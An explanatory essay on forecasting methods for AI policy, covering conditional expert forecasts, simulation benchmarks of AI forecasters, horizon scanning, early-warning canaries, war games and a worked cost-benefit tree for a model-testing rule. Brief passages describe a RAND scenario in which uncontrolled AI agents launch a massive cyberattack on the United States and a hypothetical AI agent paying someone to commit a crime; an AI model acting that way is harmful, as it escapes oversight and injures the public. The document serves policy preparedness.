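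These are conditional forecasts, so part of the rise to 1.5% may come from other things that would be likely if AI passed the test early. AI would probably be progressing faster in general and so have other dangerous abilities too. Blocking this one ability might then reduce the risk by less than the table suggests. Forecasts conditional on safeguards have the same problem, since governments that screen orders may be more careful in other ways.

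Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. A planner using the overall forecast of 0.3% would have relied on a date that was wrong by at least five years. The conditional forecast was more useful because the planner could switch to 1.5% once the test result was known. However, people who misjudged the date so badly may also have misjudged the consequences, and risks this small could take centuries to check against real events.

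METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller pilot on what would happen if AI automated AI research. Eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that "effective compute" would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018. Effective compute combines extra computing power with better methods.

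| Median forecast | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats people at month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition closed most of the gap, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. Month-long projects are therefore a good test to fund. A similar result on day-long tasks would have changed little, since many participants already expected it.

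The groups disagreed much more about the effects on society, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving in a year. The specialists' medians were above 18% for all four extreme events, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not bring their forecasts together. The written reasons suggest that the groups were partly imagining different worlds, because specialists generally took the acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were divided on this. The medians could easily have been different, since there were only 18 participants and some of their forecasts differed by factors of hundreds or more. METR presents the medians only as suggestive.

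### Replaying history in a game

In a simulation, researchers can restart the same world with one change and observe both outcomes. IARPA used this idea in its FOCUS programme, in which hundreds of people predicted how events in complex simulations would have gone if someone had acted differently. The Forecasting Research Institute is now taking the same approach with AI forecasters, using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which rival civilisations trade, fight and develop technology.

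*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) sets out a plan in which a model reads a report on a game at turn 60 and answers three kinds of question. Plain questions are about what will happen. Conditional questions add a fact about the later game, and the researchers score them using games in which that fact turned out to be true. For causal questions, the researchers edit the saved game and continue playing from there. In pilots, they changed a civilisation's government or gave it 500 gold. Telling nine AI models about the change slightly improved their average scores.

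In the November version, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) replayed each game 1,000 times to estimate the true probabilities and tested 24 models on conditional questions. When a new fact should have moved a forecast by more than five percentage points, the models moved it in the right direction 86–94% of the time. But they misjudged how far to move it, so on average their forecasts were no better after they learned the fact than before. The typical error was about 34 points, compared with about 25 points for a forecast that ignored the new fact and used the average result from other games. The models had little time to reason and saw only a summary of the game, so some of the error was unavoidable.

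For causal questions, the November study used an epidemic model instead of Freeciv. AI models forecast infections among 5,000 simulated people if a quarter, half or nine-tenths were vaccinated. All 23 AI models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. But on the same epidemics without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 AI models beat the standard equations for the spread of a disease. Where a good causal model exists, running it is probably better than asking an AI model for a forecast.

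Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, tested causal forecasts in Freeciv itself, with edits to things such as treasuries and diplomatic attitudes. Their measure of accuracy is

1 − (total error in the predicted effects)/(total size of the real effects).

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always predicts no effect scores 0. Most of the 11 AI models predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but in the main test all 11 scored below zero, from −0.08 to −0.65. An AI system with a manual of the game's rules and patterns scored 0.13. The researchers also made placebo edits that should have had almost no effect, and the models changed their forecasts about as much for these as for real edits.

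Nobody knows whether these results carry over to laws, since the game's civilisations follow fixed rules and its players do not lobby. But a ministry can easily run the same placebo test by asking its AI forecaster about an irrelevant measure, such as renaming the regulator, alongside the real one. If both measures change the forecast by the same amount, the forecast is a poor guide to the real measure's effect.

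### Can experts predict the results of trials?

Researchers can score a causal forecast when a randomised trial later measures the effect. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academics to predict how hard online workers would work at a dull typing task under 15 incentives. The experts' average forecast was quite accurate and beat 96% of the individual experts. Senior and highly cited academics did no better than others. Non-experts ranked the incentives from best to worst as well as experts did.

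*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) collected 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that try to change behaviour with measures such as redesigned letters. The average trial raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points. In trials published in academic journals, the average was 8.7 points, largely because journals are more likely to publish striking results. A planner who used the published trials as a base rate would have expected an effect about six times too large. Most forecasters also overestimated the nudge units' effects, but people who worked in such units were almost perfectly calibrated, presumably because they had seen their own failures as well as their successes.

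Picking the best policy can be harder than predicting the average effect. Milkman and colleagues (2021) tested 54 programmes to encourage exercise on about 61,000 members of a gym chain, and outside judges failed to predict which would work best.

Experts have also mispredicted the results of AI trials. Economists and machine learning specialists expected AI to save software developers a lot of time in METR's 2025 trial, but it slowed them down. A later trial by the organisation Active Site tested how access to language models affected people's laboratory skills. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters predicted its results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology did. Participants in the forecasting study also moved closer together in their estimates of the risk of an outbreak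 after seeing the results and each other's forecasts. Months of argument in the tournaments described earlier produced less convergence.

These studies suggest averaging several people's forecasts, including those of people who have run similar programmes, and expecting smaller effects than published studies report. If possible, the government should also run its own trial. This is feasible for rules affecting thousands of businesses that use AI, but not for rules on a handful of leading developers, where one unusual company could decide the result.

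### Past laws and natural experiments

Without a trial, a forecaster can look at the effects of similar laws. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, is an obvious comparison for rules on digital products. Janssen and colleagues (2022) estimated that it drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the arrival of new ones. A law that covered thousands of small AI developers could have a similar effect, but the estimate has little bearing on a law for companies that spend billions of dollars on a model and can afford lawyers.

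A before-and-after comparison can also count changes that would have happened anyway as effects of a law. Suppose serious incidents fall from ten a year to seven in a country that passes a testing law, and from ten to eight in similar countries that do not. The law's estimated effect is then one fewer incident a year, not three. That estimate may still be too high if the country passed the law after an unusually bad year, since the next year would probably have been better even without it.

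A policy's effect is easier to isolate when the policy was unexpected. When Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country in spring 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers there with programmers elsewhere in Europe. They first reported that Italian programmers' output halved for two working days, then recovered as people found ways round the ban. A later analysis, with over four times as many programmers, found instead that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. A forecast based on the first result would have needed redoing. Neither result shows what a permanent ban would do, because a few weeks is too short for employers to reorganise.

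### What will a law cover?

Some useful questions about a law are not causal. For example, someone drafting a law on large AI models needs to know how many models it will cover. According to Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute told a conference that researchers should start with questions policymakers care about instead of with the academic literature.

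The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) extrapolated trends in computing power to forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed this threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. If the law instead covered models trained with at least a tenth as much computation as the largest training run so far, the number of newly covered models would stay at 14 to 16 a year.

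If the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, then in three years the largest run will be 64 to 125 times the size of a threshold that only the largest run can reach today. A regulator with staff to examine 20 models a year will therefore soon have more models above a fixed threshold than it can examine. This forecast assumes that companies don't change their training runs in response to the law, but some may keep them just below the threshold. It also doesn't show whether examining a model makes an incident less likely.

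### Policies that work in many futures

When nobody can forecast a law's effect with confidence, planners can look for an option that does tolerably well whichever forecast is right. RAND researchers developed a method for this called robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes describe in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts run each option through a computer model under thousands of combinations of assumptions. They then look for what the bad results have in common, change the option to address it and run the model again.

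An invented example has three options and three futures. Each figure is the total cost of incidents and of complying with the law, in billions of dollars.

| Option | Slow progress | Fast progress, little danger | Fast progress, much danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No testing law | 1 | 4 | 40 |
| Strict law now | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Light law that tightens on a warning sign | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The "regret" of an option in a given future is how much more it costs than the best option for that future. The light law is never the cheapest option, but its regret is at most 4, compared with 7 for the strict law and 28 for having no law.

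This also makes the forecaster's job easier, because a rough probability can be enough to choose a policy. If the first two futures are equally likely, the light law has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of the dangerous future is between about 6% and 56%. Experts who put that chance at 10% and 50% can therefore both support the law, while someone who wants no law has to argue that the chance is below about 6%.

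The method still requires causal forecasts, because every number in the table is one. Analysts can also change the answer by adding an extreme future or leaving one out, so opponents of an option should have a say in which futures to include. The light law depends on noticing the warning sign in time. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reconsidering a plan, such as AI completing several-week software projects unaided. In the biological study, a trigger based on the virology test would have prompted a review in April 2025, while a review scheduled for the date most experts expected would have come at least five years late.

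## How can developments nobody has asked about be found?

Forecasters can only estimate the chance of something that somebody has thought to ask about. In 2006, President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed how these policies might affect the environment, and the harm became apparent only much later. Sutherland and Ockendon explain in *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019) that this lapse led to the first annual scan of conservation issues in 2009.

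Horizon scanning doesn't produce probabilities. It produces a short list of little-known developments, and someone can then write forecasting questions about them.

### One scan, step by step

The seventeenth conservation scan used a modified Delphi method. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes the steps.

1. Twenty-six scientists, practitioners and policymakers consulted about 700 people. Each participant then submitted two to five little-known developments that might affect conservation within 5–10 years, which gave 96 topics in all.
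2. The organisers removed six topics about current shifts in funding and merged duplicates, leaving 88.
3. Each participant privately scored every topic from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact. Because people tire as they work through a long list, the organisers sent it out in three different orders. They then converted the scores to ranks.
4. The organisers shortlisted 35 of the best-ranked topics, generally leaving out any that more than 55% of participants had already heard of. Each participant looked into four or five topics that someone else had submitted.
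5. At a workshop in September 2025, the group discussed each topic and then scored it again. The 15 topics with the best median ranks made the final list.

The organisers use medians because a single participant can't shift them much. But this means that if one person ranks a topic first and everyone else ranks it about 60th, the topic drops out, even if that person is the only one who understands it. In the 2026 scan, participants could argue for keeping a low-ranked topic, which partly solved this problem.

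Three of the final 15 topics involved AI: machine-learning programs small enough to run on cheap battery-powered sensors, AI chips that use light instead of electricity, and "digital twins", which are detailed simulations of real places or systems. One concern was that the sensors may not store raw recordings, so later researchers could not check or reanalyse them. A forecast of AI capabilities would be unlikely to include this problem, because the problem depends on how one profession uses the technology.

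The list leaves out well-known developments, however important they are, so it is not a ranking of the most serious threats. Planners also have to turn its topics into questions. If a scan of AI produces the topic "AI agents hiring people for physical jobs", for example, a planner could ask whether a court will find by the end of 2028 that an AI agent, without a person telling it to, paid someone to commit a crime. AI forecasters make it practical to ask several such questions about every topic on the shortlist.

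### How good are the choices?

Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten Years On*, reviewed what had become of the 15 topics from the first scan.

| Effects by the time of the review | Number of topics |
|---|---|
| Widespread | 5 |
| Moderate | 6 |
| Low | 1 |
| Not emerged | 3 |

The five successes included microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to collect environmental data. To judge the topics, the reviewers wrote a short review of each one, counted the scientific and news articles that mentioned it before and after 2009, and scored its change in importance in a Delphi-style exercise (Wintle and colleagues, 2020, *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*).

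This is a respectable result, but Sutherland and Ockendon's summary, that "almost all" the topics had grown in importance, overstates what the table shows. The reviewers also included the scan's organisers. Article counts need care too, because they rise for most topics as science grows. If the total number of papers increases by 4% a year, a topic with a constant share will have 48% more papers after ten years.

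A bigger problem is that there is nothing to compare the 15 topics with. Suppose five of the topics chosen for 2026 have become important by 2035, the same share as in the first scan. If 8 of the roughly 70 rejected topics have also become important, the participants chose well, because 33% of their choices became important compared with 11% of the rest. If 23 of the rejected topics have, the organisers could have done as well by drawing 15 at random. Publishing the rejected topics now would make this check possible.

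Even that would not count developments that nobody submitted. If 40 important developments affected wildlife over a decade and a scan had listed only five of them, it would have missed 35, however few false alarms it raised. Wintle and colleagues write that researchers have rarely tried to evaluate scans and still need to study what scans miss.

Organisers can also make a scan look more accurate by choosing which topics to revisit. In 2026, Sutherland and colleagues looked back at six of the 15 topics in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2016* (Sutherland, Broad and colleagues, 2016). They didn't discuss some of the others, such as electric pulse trawling and the building of artificial islands, which appear in the 2016 paper's summary.

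One of the six topics they revisit is "artificial superintelligence", which they say has developed rapidly. Their evidence is that AI now does jobs such as identifying species and making maps. This is progress, but it isn't superintelligence. A topic without resolution criteria can look like a success after almost any advance in AI.

Another warning was about unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 prevents it for at least 16 years. The warning would be a false alarm in a simple count, although a warning is useful if it leads people to prevent the harm. Sutherland and colleagues accept that nobody can tell whether a scan influenced what happened.

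Defenders of scanning reply that accuracy is the wrong test. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) describes the 2026 scan as more like a risk register than a prediction, meant to improve preparedness. Preparedness had room to improve in 2010, when 77% of respondents in a survey of 12 conservation organisations had not heard of microplastic pollution and 54% had not heard of synthetic meat.

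By 2018, awareness of all 15 topics had risen, but microplastics had become so widely known that the scan may have contributed little to awareness of them. The share of organisations working on a topic had risen for nine topics and fallen for six. A better test of the defenders' claim would be to send the list to a random half of a group of organisations and see whether they start work on the topics sooner than the others. The low cost is a good argument for scanning. The organisers' budget was £9,000 a year, or £600 per published topic, though this probably excludes most of the participants' time.

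### How governments scan

Inside government, someone also has to act on the list. In the UK, the Day Review recommended that scans focus on specific areas, look beyond the current parliament and produce short reports, with support from the people who would use them in decisions. Wintle and colleagues say it is unclear how far departments have followed this advice. The UK Parliament's science office, POST, also scans for policy issues likely to emerge over five years. The aim, according to its *Horizon Scan 2024* (2024), is to help decision-makers anticipate developments, manage risks and pursue opportunities.

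The Australian government has used a more continuous system to watch for animal and plant diseases. Software collects news, research and social media posts, and registered experts promote the important items and reject the junk. In one case, the system picked up a report of oyster herpes on a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected French one. Further searching showed that French oyster farms that the disease had closed were selling their equipment abroad. Australia then began decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival.

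Software can only find what is publicly available online, and someone has to choose the search terms. These limits matter a great deal for AI, because companies test new models privately and a new kind of behaviour may not have a name to search for yet. Experts can fill some of the gaps, but Sutherland and Ockendon had particular trouble finding people who knew a wide range of new technologies.

A yearly scan may also be too slow. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will come too late if AI transforms society in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators continuously. For AI, a small group meeting every month or two would probably be more useful than a large annual workshop.

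### Early warning signs of AI advances

Once planners have a particular development in mind, they can use the method proposed in *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) to find early warning signs, or "canaries". Experts list the milestones on the way to the development, then draw an arrow from each milestone to every other milestone it would make easier to reach. The canaries are the milestones that have many outgoing arrows or lie on the only route to an important later step.

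Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking people about the limits they encounter in their own work. To study election manipulation, for example, researchers could interview people who run online influence campaigns, who might say that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Specialists in language and AI could then map the abilities a more convincing bot would need.

In a second illustration, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts about what AI lacked compared with an average adult to draw a map. One candidate canary was flexible memory, the ability to store and reuse knowledge. On the map, this ability leads to continual learning, which means learning from changing data and revising old interpretations. The other candidates were the abilities to represent information as separate parts that can be recombined and to reason about things that can't be seen,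 such as intentions. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves, so it shows how the method works but not what a panel of experts would conclude.

None of these canaries comes with a test, so observers could argue for years about whether one has appeared. The virology test described in the previous section was a better warning sign in this respect, because anyone could compare an AI model's score with the specialists' score. A canary also has to appear early enough for people to act, but Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that very rapid progress might follow some canaries. They also mention the risk that a good map could speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on.

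Officials would rather investigate some false alarms than miss a major advance. Suppose an investigation costs $200,000 and would prevent a $50 million loss if the warning were real. It is worthwhile if the chance that the warning is real is above 0.4%. At 0.4%, however, officials would investigate about 250 warnings for every real one, and they would probably stop paying attention long before they reached a real one.

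### Scenarios and war games

Cremer and Whittlestone's method requires planners to first choose an event to worry about, and scenario planning can help them choose. In a common version, planners pick two important uncertainties, such as whether AI progress will be fast or slow and whether the best models will be free to download or controlled by a few companies. This gives four possible futures, and the planners work out what might happen in each. If progress is fast and anyone can download the best models, planners will soon have to ask how a government could withdraw a dangerous model after thousands of people have copied it.

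Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing AI scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and have not been adequately prepared for. The scenarios don't have to be likely. They point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they think the chance is low.

War games have people make decisions within a scenario. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, 10 to 16 players spend two hours responding to an AI crisis, often playing the US president's senior security advisers. Girven, who works on the exercises, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year.

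*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Players first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support. The players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted an aggressive response that would bypass normal government procedures. Those more worried about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

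A government could, for example, agree in advance which test results would count as AGI in an emergency plan. Otherwise officials may spend the first hours of a crisis arguing about the definition.

Another *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that four groups played, in which a massive cyberattack hits the United States. About a week later in game time, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents caused it. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or AI. They also thought the government lacked the staff to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly and had no plan for finding and shutting down infected machines. Forecasters could estimate whether such gaps will close, for example whether by 2028 the government will be able to trace an attack to an AI agent within 48 hours.

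The games don't show how likely any of these crises is. Players also respond to events that RAND's designers have already imagined, so the games are better at revealing overlooked consequences than unimagined threats. RAND runs them because it thinks American policy on AGI will probably develop more through crises than through laws passed in advance.

### Had anyone asked about the mathematics breakthrough?

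OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 surprised most forecasters, even though Metaculus, AI Impacts and LEAP had all asked about AI and the Millennium Prize problems about a year or more beforehand. The forecasts were too low. A scan using the conservationists' rules would have added little, because participants would probably have rejected the topic as too well known.

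However, these questions covered only whether or when AI would solve such a problem, not what would happen afterwards, such as the dispute over who deserved the credit. A science ministry could have explored the consequences in a two-hour exercise in 2025 without believing a solution was likely. If it ran exercises on 20 events, each with a 5% chance of happening within a year, it should expect to need the results of about one of them.

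## How are the methods combined on one decision?

A decision about AI usually depends on several kinds of question, so planners have to match a method to each one. Published guides for doing this go back at least to 1971, when Chambers, Mullick and Smith compared 18 techniques in the Harvard Business Review on features such as accuracy, cost and the data each technique needs. Georgoff and Murdick's *Manager's Guide to Forecasting* (1986) rated 20 methods on 16 criteria. Armstrong points out in *Selecting Forecasting Methods* (2001) that Georgoff and Murdick cited only ten empirical studies for these 320 ratings and relied mainly on their own opinions.

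### Armstrong's selection tree

Armstrong's guide, which draws on published comparisons of methods, is a tree of questions that leads to one of ten methods. The first question is whether the forecaster has enough objective data. Without enough data, the forecaster has to use judgement, and the choice of method depends on whether large changes are likely, whether the people involved are in conflict and whether the forecast has to compare policies. With enough data, the choice depends mostly on how well the forecaster understands the causes. If the causes are well understood and large changes are likely, Armstrong recommends an econometric model, which estimates how causes such as price and income affect the result. If several methods give useful forecasts, he recommends combining them.

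In a study of how quickly groups could assemble a construction toy, human judgement was more accurate than two statistical models when only two or four past attempts were available, but less accurate when there were eight. For American air travel in the 1960s, an econometric model had an average error of 4.2% one year ahead, compared with 6.8% for the aviation agency's judgemental forecasts. Five years ahead, the model's error was 6.2% and the agency's was 42.1%, though this comparison covers only two forecasts.

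AI questions fit the tree badly. METR has measured time horizons for many models, but it keeps replacing the tasks, so it is hard to tell whether there are enough data. AI also involves large changes whose causes are poorly understood, whereas the air travel model did well because economists already knew what drives demand for flights. The tree predates AI forecasters and has no branch for prediction markets. It also doesn't account for whether anyone will be able to tell if the forecast came true.

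Armstrong suggests "judgmental bootstrapping" as one way to compare policies. Experts forecast the results of about 20 invented plans, then an analyst fits a formula to their answers and applies it to other plans. This makes the experts' forecasts more consistent, but it assumes that they understand how the policy works, which is often the main thing in doubt with a new law on AI.

### Splitting up the decision

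Suppose a government is deciding whether to require outside testing of the strongest AI models before release, starting in 2028. Officials need to know when AI agents will complete month-long software tasks, how widely firms will use those agents a year later, and whether the rule would reduce serious incidents. They also need to know what these questions leave out.

The capability question concerns a measured series over a year or two, so trend extrapolation is the natural method. A month of work is about 160 hours, and METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 would have to double 2.6 times to reach that. It would do so by August 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months, and by May 2028 if it doubles every seven. A 2.3-fold error in the horizon, which ErnestScribbler considered possible, would move these dates by four to eight months.

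Results from inside AI companies provide a cross-check. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the research tasks staff delegate to them that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of roughly three hours on such work. With three hours as the starting point, the same two doubling times give August 2028 and March 2030.

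OpenAI had also announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", which could do tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The two reports are compatible, because OpenAI's definition of the intern covers only "well-defined" tasks and sets no success rate. The government's question therefore has to specify the kind of task and the success rate. The example below uses METR's kind of task and a 50% success rate.

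For deployment, officials can start from the adoption curve of existing coding agents and check it by asking managers about their own firms' plans. Managers may be poor judges of what other firms will do. Armstrong describes a study of two referendums in Oregon in which 70% of people who voted yes expected the measure to pass, compared with 25% of those who voted no. Political experts predicted both results more accurately than voters did. A few independent experts should therefore forecast the national total.

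Officials need a causal forecast to judge whether the rule would reduce incidents. They can start from the record of similar rules, such as compulsory safety tests for other products, but they need to choose the cases fairly. Armstrong criticises the US Environmental Protection Agency for judging the risk of oil spills at a proposed refinery in Maine from a single British port. The agency would have done better to rate all ports for similarity without looking at their spill records, and then look up the records of the most similar ones. The same procedure would stop officials from picking only the testing laws that worked.

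Specialists can then estimate the effect in parts. Suppose 60% of serious incidents would come from models that the rule covers, tests would find the fault behind half of those, and developers would fix 80% of the faults found. The rule would then prevent 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80, or 24%, of serious incidents. Choosing specialists who have practised forecasting helps. Leech and Yagudin's IFP article describes a comparison on 217 questions about infectious disease in which experts with forecasting experience did best.

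Role-playing is a useful cross-check here because companies and regulators want different things. Armstrong reports that role-playing predicts the outcome of conflicts between two parties better than experts do. A team playing an AI company might keep its best model for internal use and release only weaker ones. If real companies did the same, the rule would cover fewer than 60% of incidents.

Officials can use horizon scanning to look for what the three questions have missed. They could check the result by counting how many recent serious incidents the rule would have covered. If 6 out of 20 came from models that developers abroad had released for anyone to download, the plan needs a separate way to handle such models.

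### Multiplying out the tree

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Officials put the chance that month-long agents arrive by the end of 2027 at 60%. If they arrive, the chance that at least a quarter of firms use them a year later is 40%. The table shows what these chances imply for 2029.

| Situation | Probability | Serious incidents without the rule | Incidents the rule prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
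| Month-long agents, wide use | 0.60 × 0.40 = 24% | 10 | 2.4 |
| Month-long agents, narrow use | 0.60 × 0.60 = 36% | 4 | 0.96 |
| No month-long agents by the end of 2027 | 40% | 2 | 0.48 |

Weighting each row by its probability gives 4.64 expected incidents without the rule, of which the rule prevents 1.11. If each incident does $500 million of damage, the benefit is $557 million. If the rule costs $300 million a year in testing and delays, it is worth having. But the inputs are uncertain, so officials should vary them one at a time.

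| Input | Range tried | Benefit of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of month-long agents by the end of 2027 | 30% to 90% | $398 million to $715 million |
| Chance of wide use if they arrive | 20% to 60% | $470 million to $643 million |
| Damage per incident | $300 million to $1 billion | $334 million to $1,114 million |
| Share of incidents the rule prevents | 5% to 50% | $116 million to $1,160 million |

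Only the last input takes the benefit below the cost. The rule is worthwhile if it prevents more than about 13% of incidents, so officials would learn more from research on testing than from a better estimate of when month-long agents will arrive. For example, they could give testers older models with known faults, without telling them what the faults are, and count how many the testers find.

The rule in the example would also no longer be worthwhile if its true cost were above $557 million. Sarma and colleagues warn that some harms of regulation are hard to count, such as research that nobody starts and rules that favour large companies over start-ups.

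Using 24% in every row may also be a mistake, because the most capable and widely used agents may be the hardest to test. If the rule prevented only 5% of incidents in the top row, the total benefit would fall to $329 million, barely more than the cost. Officials should therefore ask about the rule's effect in each situation separately.

### When to average forecasts

Officials will often receive several forecasts for the same branch of a tree. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of an AI incident costing over $10 billion in 2029 at 2%, 10% and 40%. The mean is 17% and the median is 10%. Another common method is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability p to odds, o = p/(1 − p), and combines them as

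G = (o1 × o2 × o3)^(1/3), with a pooled probability of G/(1 + G).

The odds are 0.020, 0.111 and 0.667, so G is 0.115 and the pooled probability is about 10%.

Extreme forecasts affect the formulas differently. If the lowest forecast were 0.01% instead of 2%, the mean would still be about 17% and the median 10%, but the geometric mean of odds would be only 2%. The geometric mean of odds therefore suits a group whose members can be trusted not to give careless answers near 0% or 100%.

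The best choice also depends on why the forecasters differ. If one of the three is right and there is no way to tell which, the chance is the mean, 17%. But if forecasters have independent evidence, any average can be too cautious. Suppose two forecasters both start from a base rate of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and each finds a different piece of evidence that doubles the odds. Both will say 18%, so any average of their forecasts is also 18%. But together, the two pieces of evidence raise the odds to 4 to 9, or 31%.

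When forecasters answer the same question under the same resolution criteria, the median is a reasonable default. But suppose an emergency response team is worth its cost only if the chance is above 12%, and the mean forecast is above that threshold while the median is below it. Whether to hire the team then depends on which average is used, so it is worth finding out why the forecasters disagree before choosing one.

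The forecasters may have been answering different questions. The one who said 2% might count only incidents that a court blames on an AI model, while the one who said 40% might count any incident involving one. If so, officials should rewrite the criteria and ask again. Similarly, the average of METR's 27 hours and the three hours implied by OpenAI's figures would describe neither benchmark tasks nor research at OpenAI. Naam argues that forecasters should now rely on data from real work. That makes sense for estimating how much work firms can hand over to AI, but a dangerous ability may matter even if it appears only on well-specified tasks.

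### Triggers for a review

The government will have to decide while some uncertainty remains, so it can agree in advance on triggers, observable thresholds at which it will review the plan. Two examples from Sarma and colleagues are AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume AGI is a long way off.

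The software trigger is easier to check than the research one, because someone would have to decide what counts as half of research, and most of the evidence is inside AI companies. Sarma and colleagues note that a company may not want to publish such figures if its competitors don't, and suggest that the industry or governments agree on a common way of reporting them.

They also advise against treating triggers as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and nearly solved tests designed to last for years, but none of these achievements alone led to a dramatic change in policy. People dispute what a threshold means once AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. A trigger for a review avoids some of this difficulty, because officials only have to agree to meet and look at the evidence.

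A government can use labour-market data to trigger help for workers, but Sarma and colleagues point out that it has to prepare the help beforehand, because expanding unemployment insurance or retraining can take years of legislation and administrative work.

A trigger also has to come early enough. If setting up a testing office takes a year, the government must start a year before the horizon reaches 160 hours. The horizon will then be about 49 hours if it doubles every seven months, or about 16 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months. Models had already passed 16 hours by November 2026, so a government that takes the faster trend seriously should already be preparing.

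Measuring such long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. At the same rate, using 160-hour tasks instead would cost over $5 million. That is a lot for a research group but little compared with the $300 million annual cost of the rule in the example.

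The tree can show whether waiting for a trigger is worthwhile. If month-long agents don't arrive by the end of 2027, the rule prevents only $240 million of damage in 2029, which is $60 million less than it costs. Starting the rule only once they arrive would save 0.40 × $60 million, or $24 million on average. But the losses would outweigh this saving if officials missed the trigger more than about 9% of the time when agents did arrive. On these numbers, it seems simpler to start the rule in 2028 and review it later.

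### Why officials leave forecasts unused

Officials often ignore even good forecasts. According to Sarma and colleagues, one reason is that forecasts seldom show how a decision would change the outcome. Another is that a probability comes without an explanation. Leech and Yagudin quote the superforecaster Michael Story on the British government's response to COVID-19. According to Story, Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, said that some of the most useful material he received explained what was going on rather than forecasting what would happen, which helped officials think about their options.

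Armstrong helped run a survey of 322 researchers, teachers, practitioners and decision-makers. Respondents rated accuracy as the most important quality of a forecasting method, at 6.2 out of 7, and rated ease of interpretation 5.7. For forecasts about policy interventions, experts rated savings from better decisions above accuracy.

Advisers also have reasons to avoid giving numbers. At the conference in Harvard Kennedy School's report, Tetlock said that high-status experts have little to gain from a forecast that can be scored, because "the best they can do is tie". Leech and Yagudin suggest anonymous polls within an office, which let junior staff say a plan will probably fail without having to contradict a superior.

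Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, told the same conference that she wanted predictive tools to take her "up to the point of decision" but no further. In the example, officials still have to decide how much preventing an incident is worth. Two ministers could accept every probability in the tree and still disagree about the rule because they value prevention differently.

Karger advises starting from the questions policymakers care about, which would change what the forecasters in this example work on. A minister is more likely to ask how many testers to hire by January 2028, what companies will do to avoid the rule, and what evidence would justify repealing it than to ask for the probability that an AI agent will complete a 160-hour task. The forecasters could begin their briefing with the finding that the rule pays for itself if it prevents about 13% of serious incidents,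 then explain why they expect it to prevent 24% and which results would change their minds.
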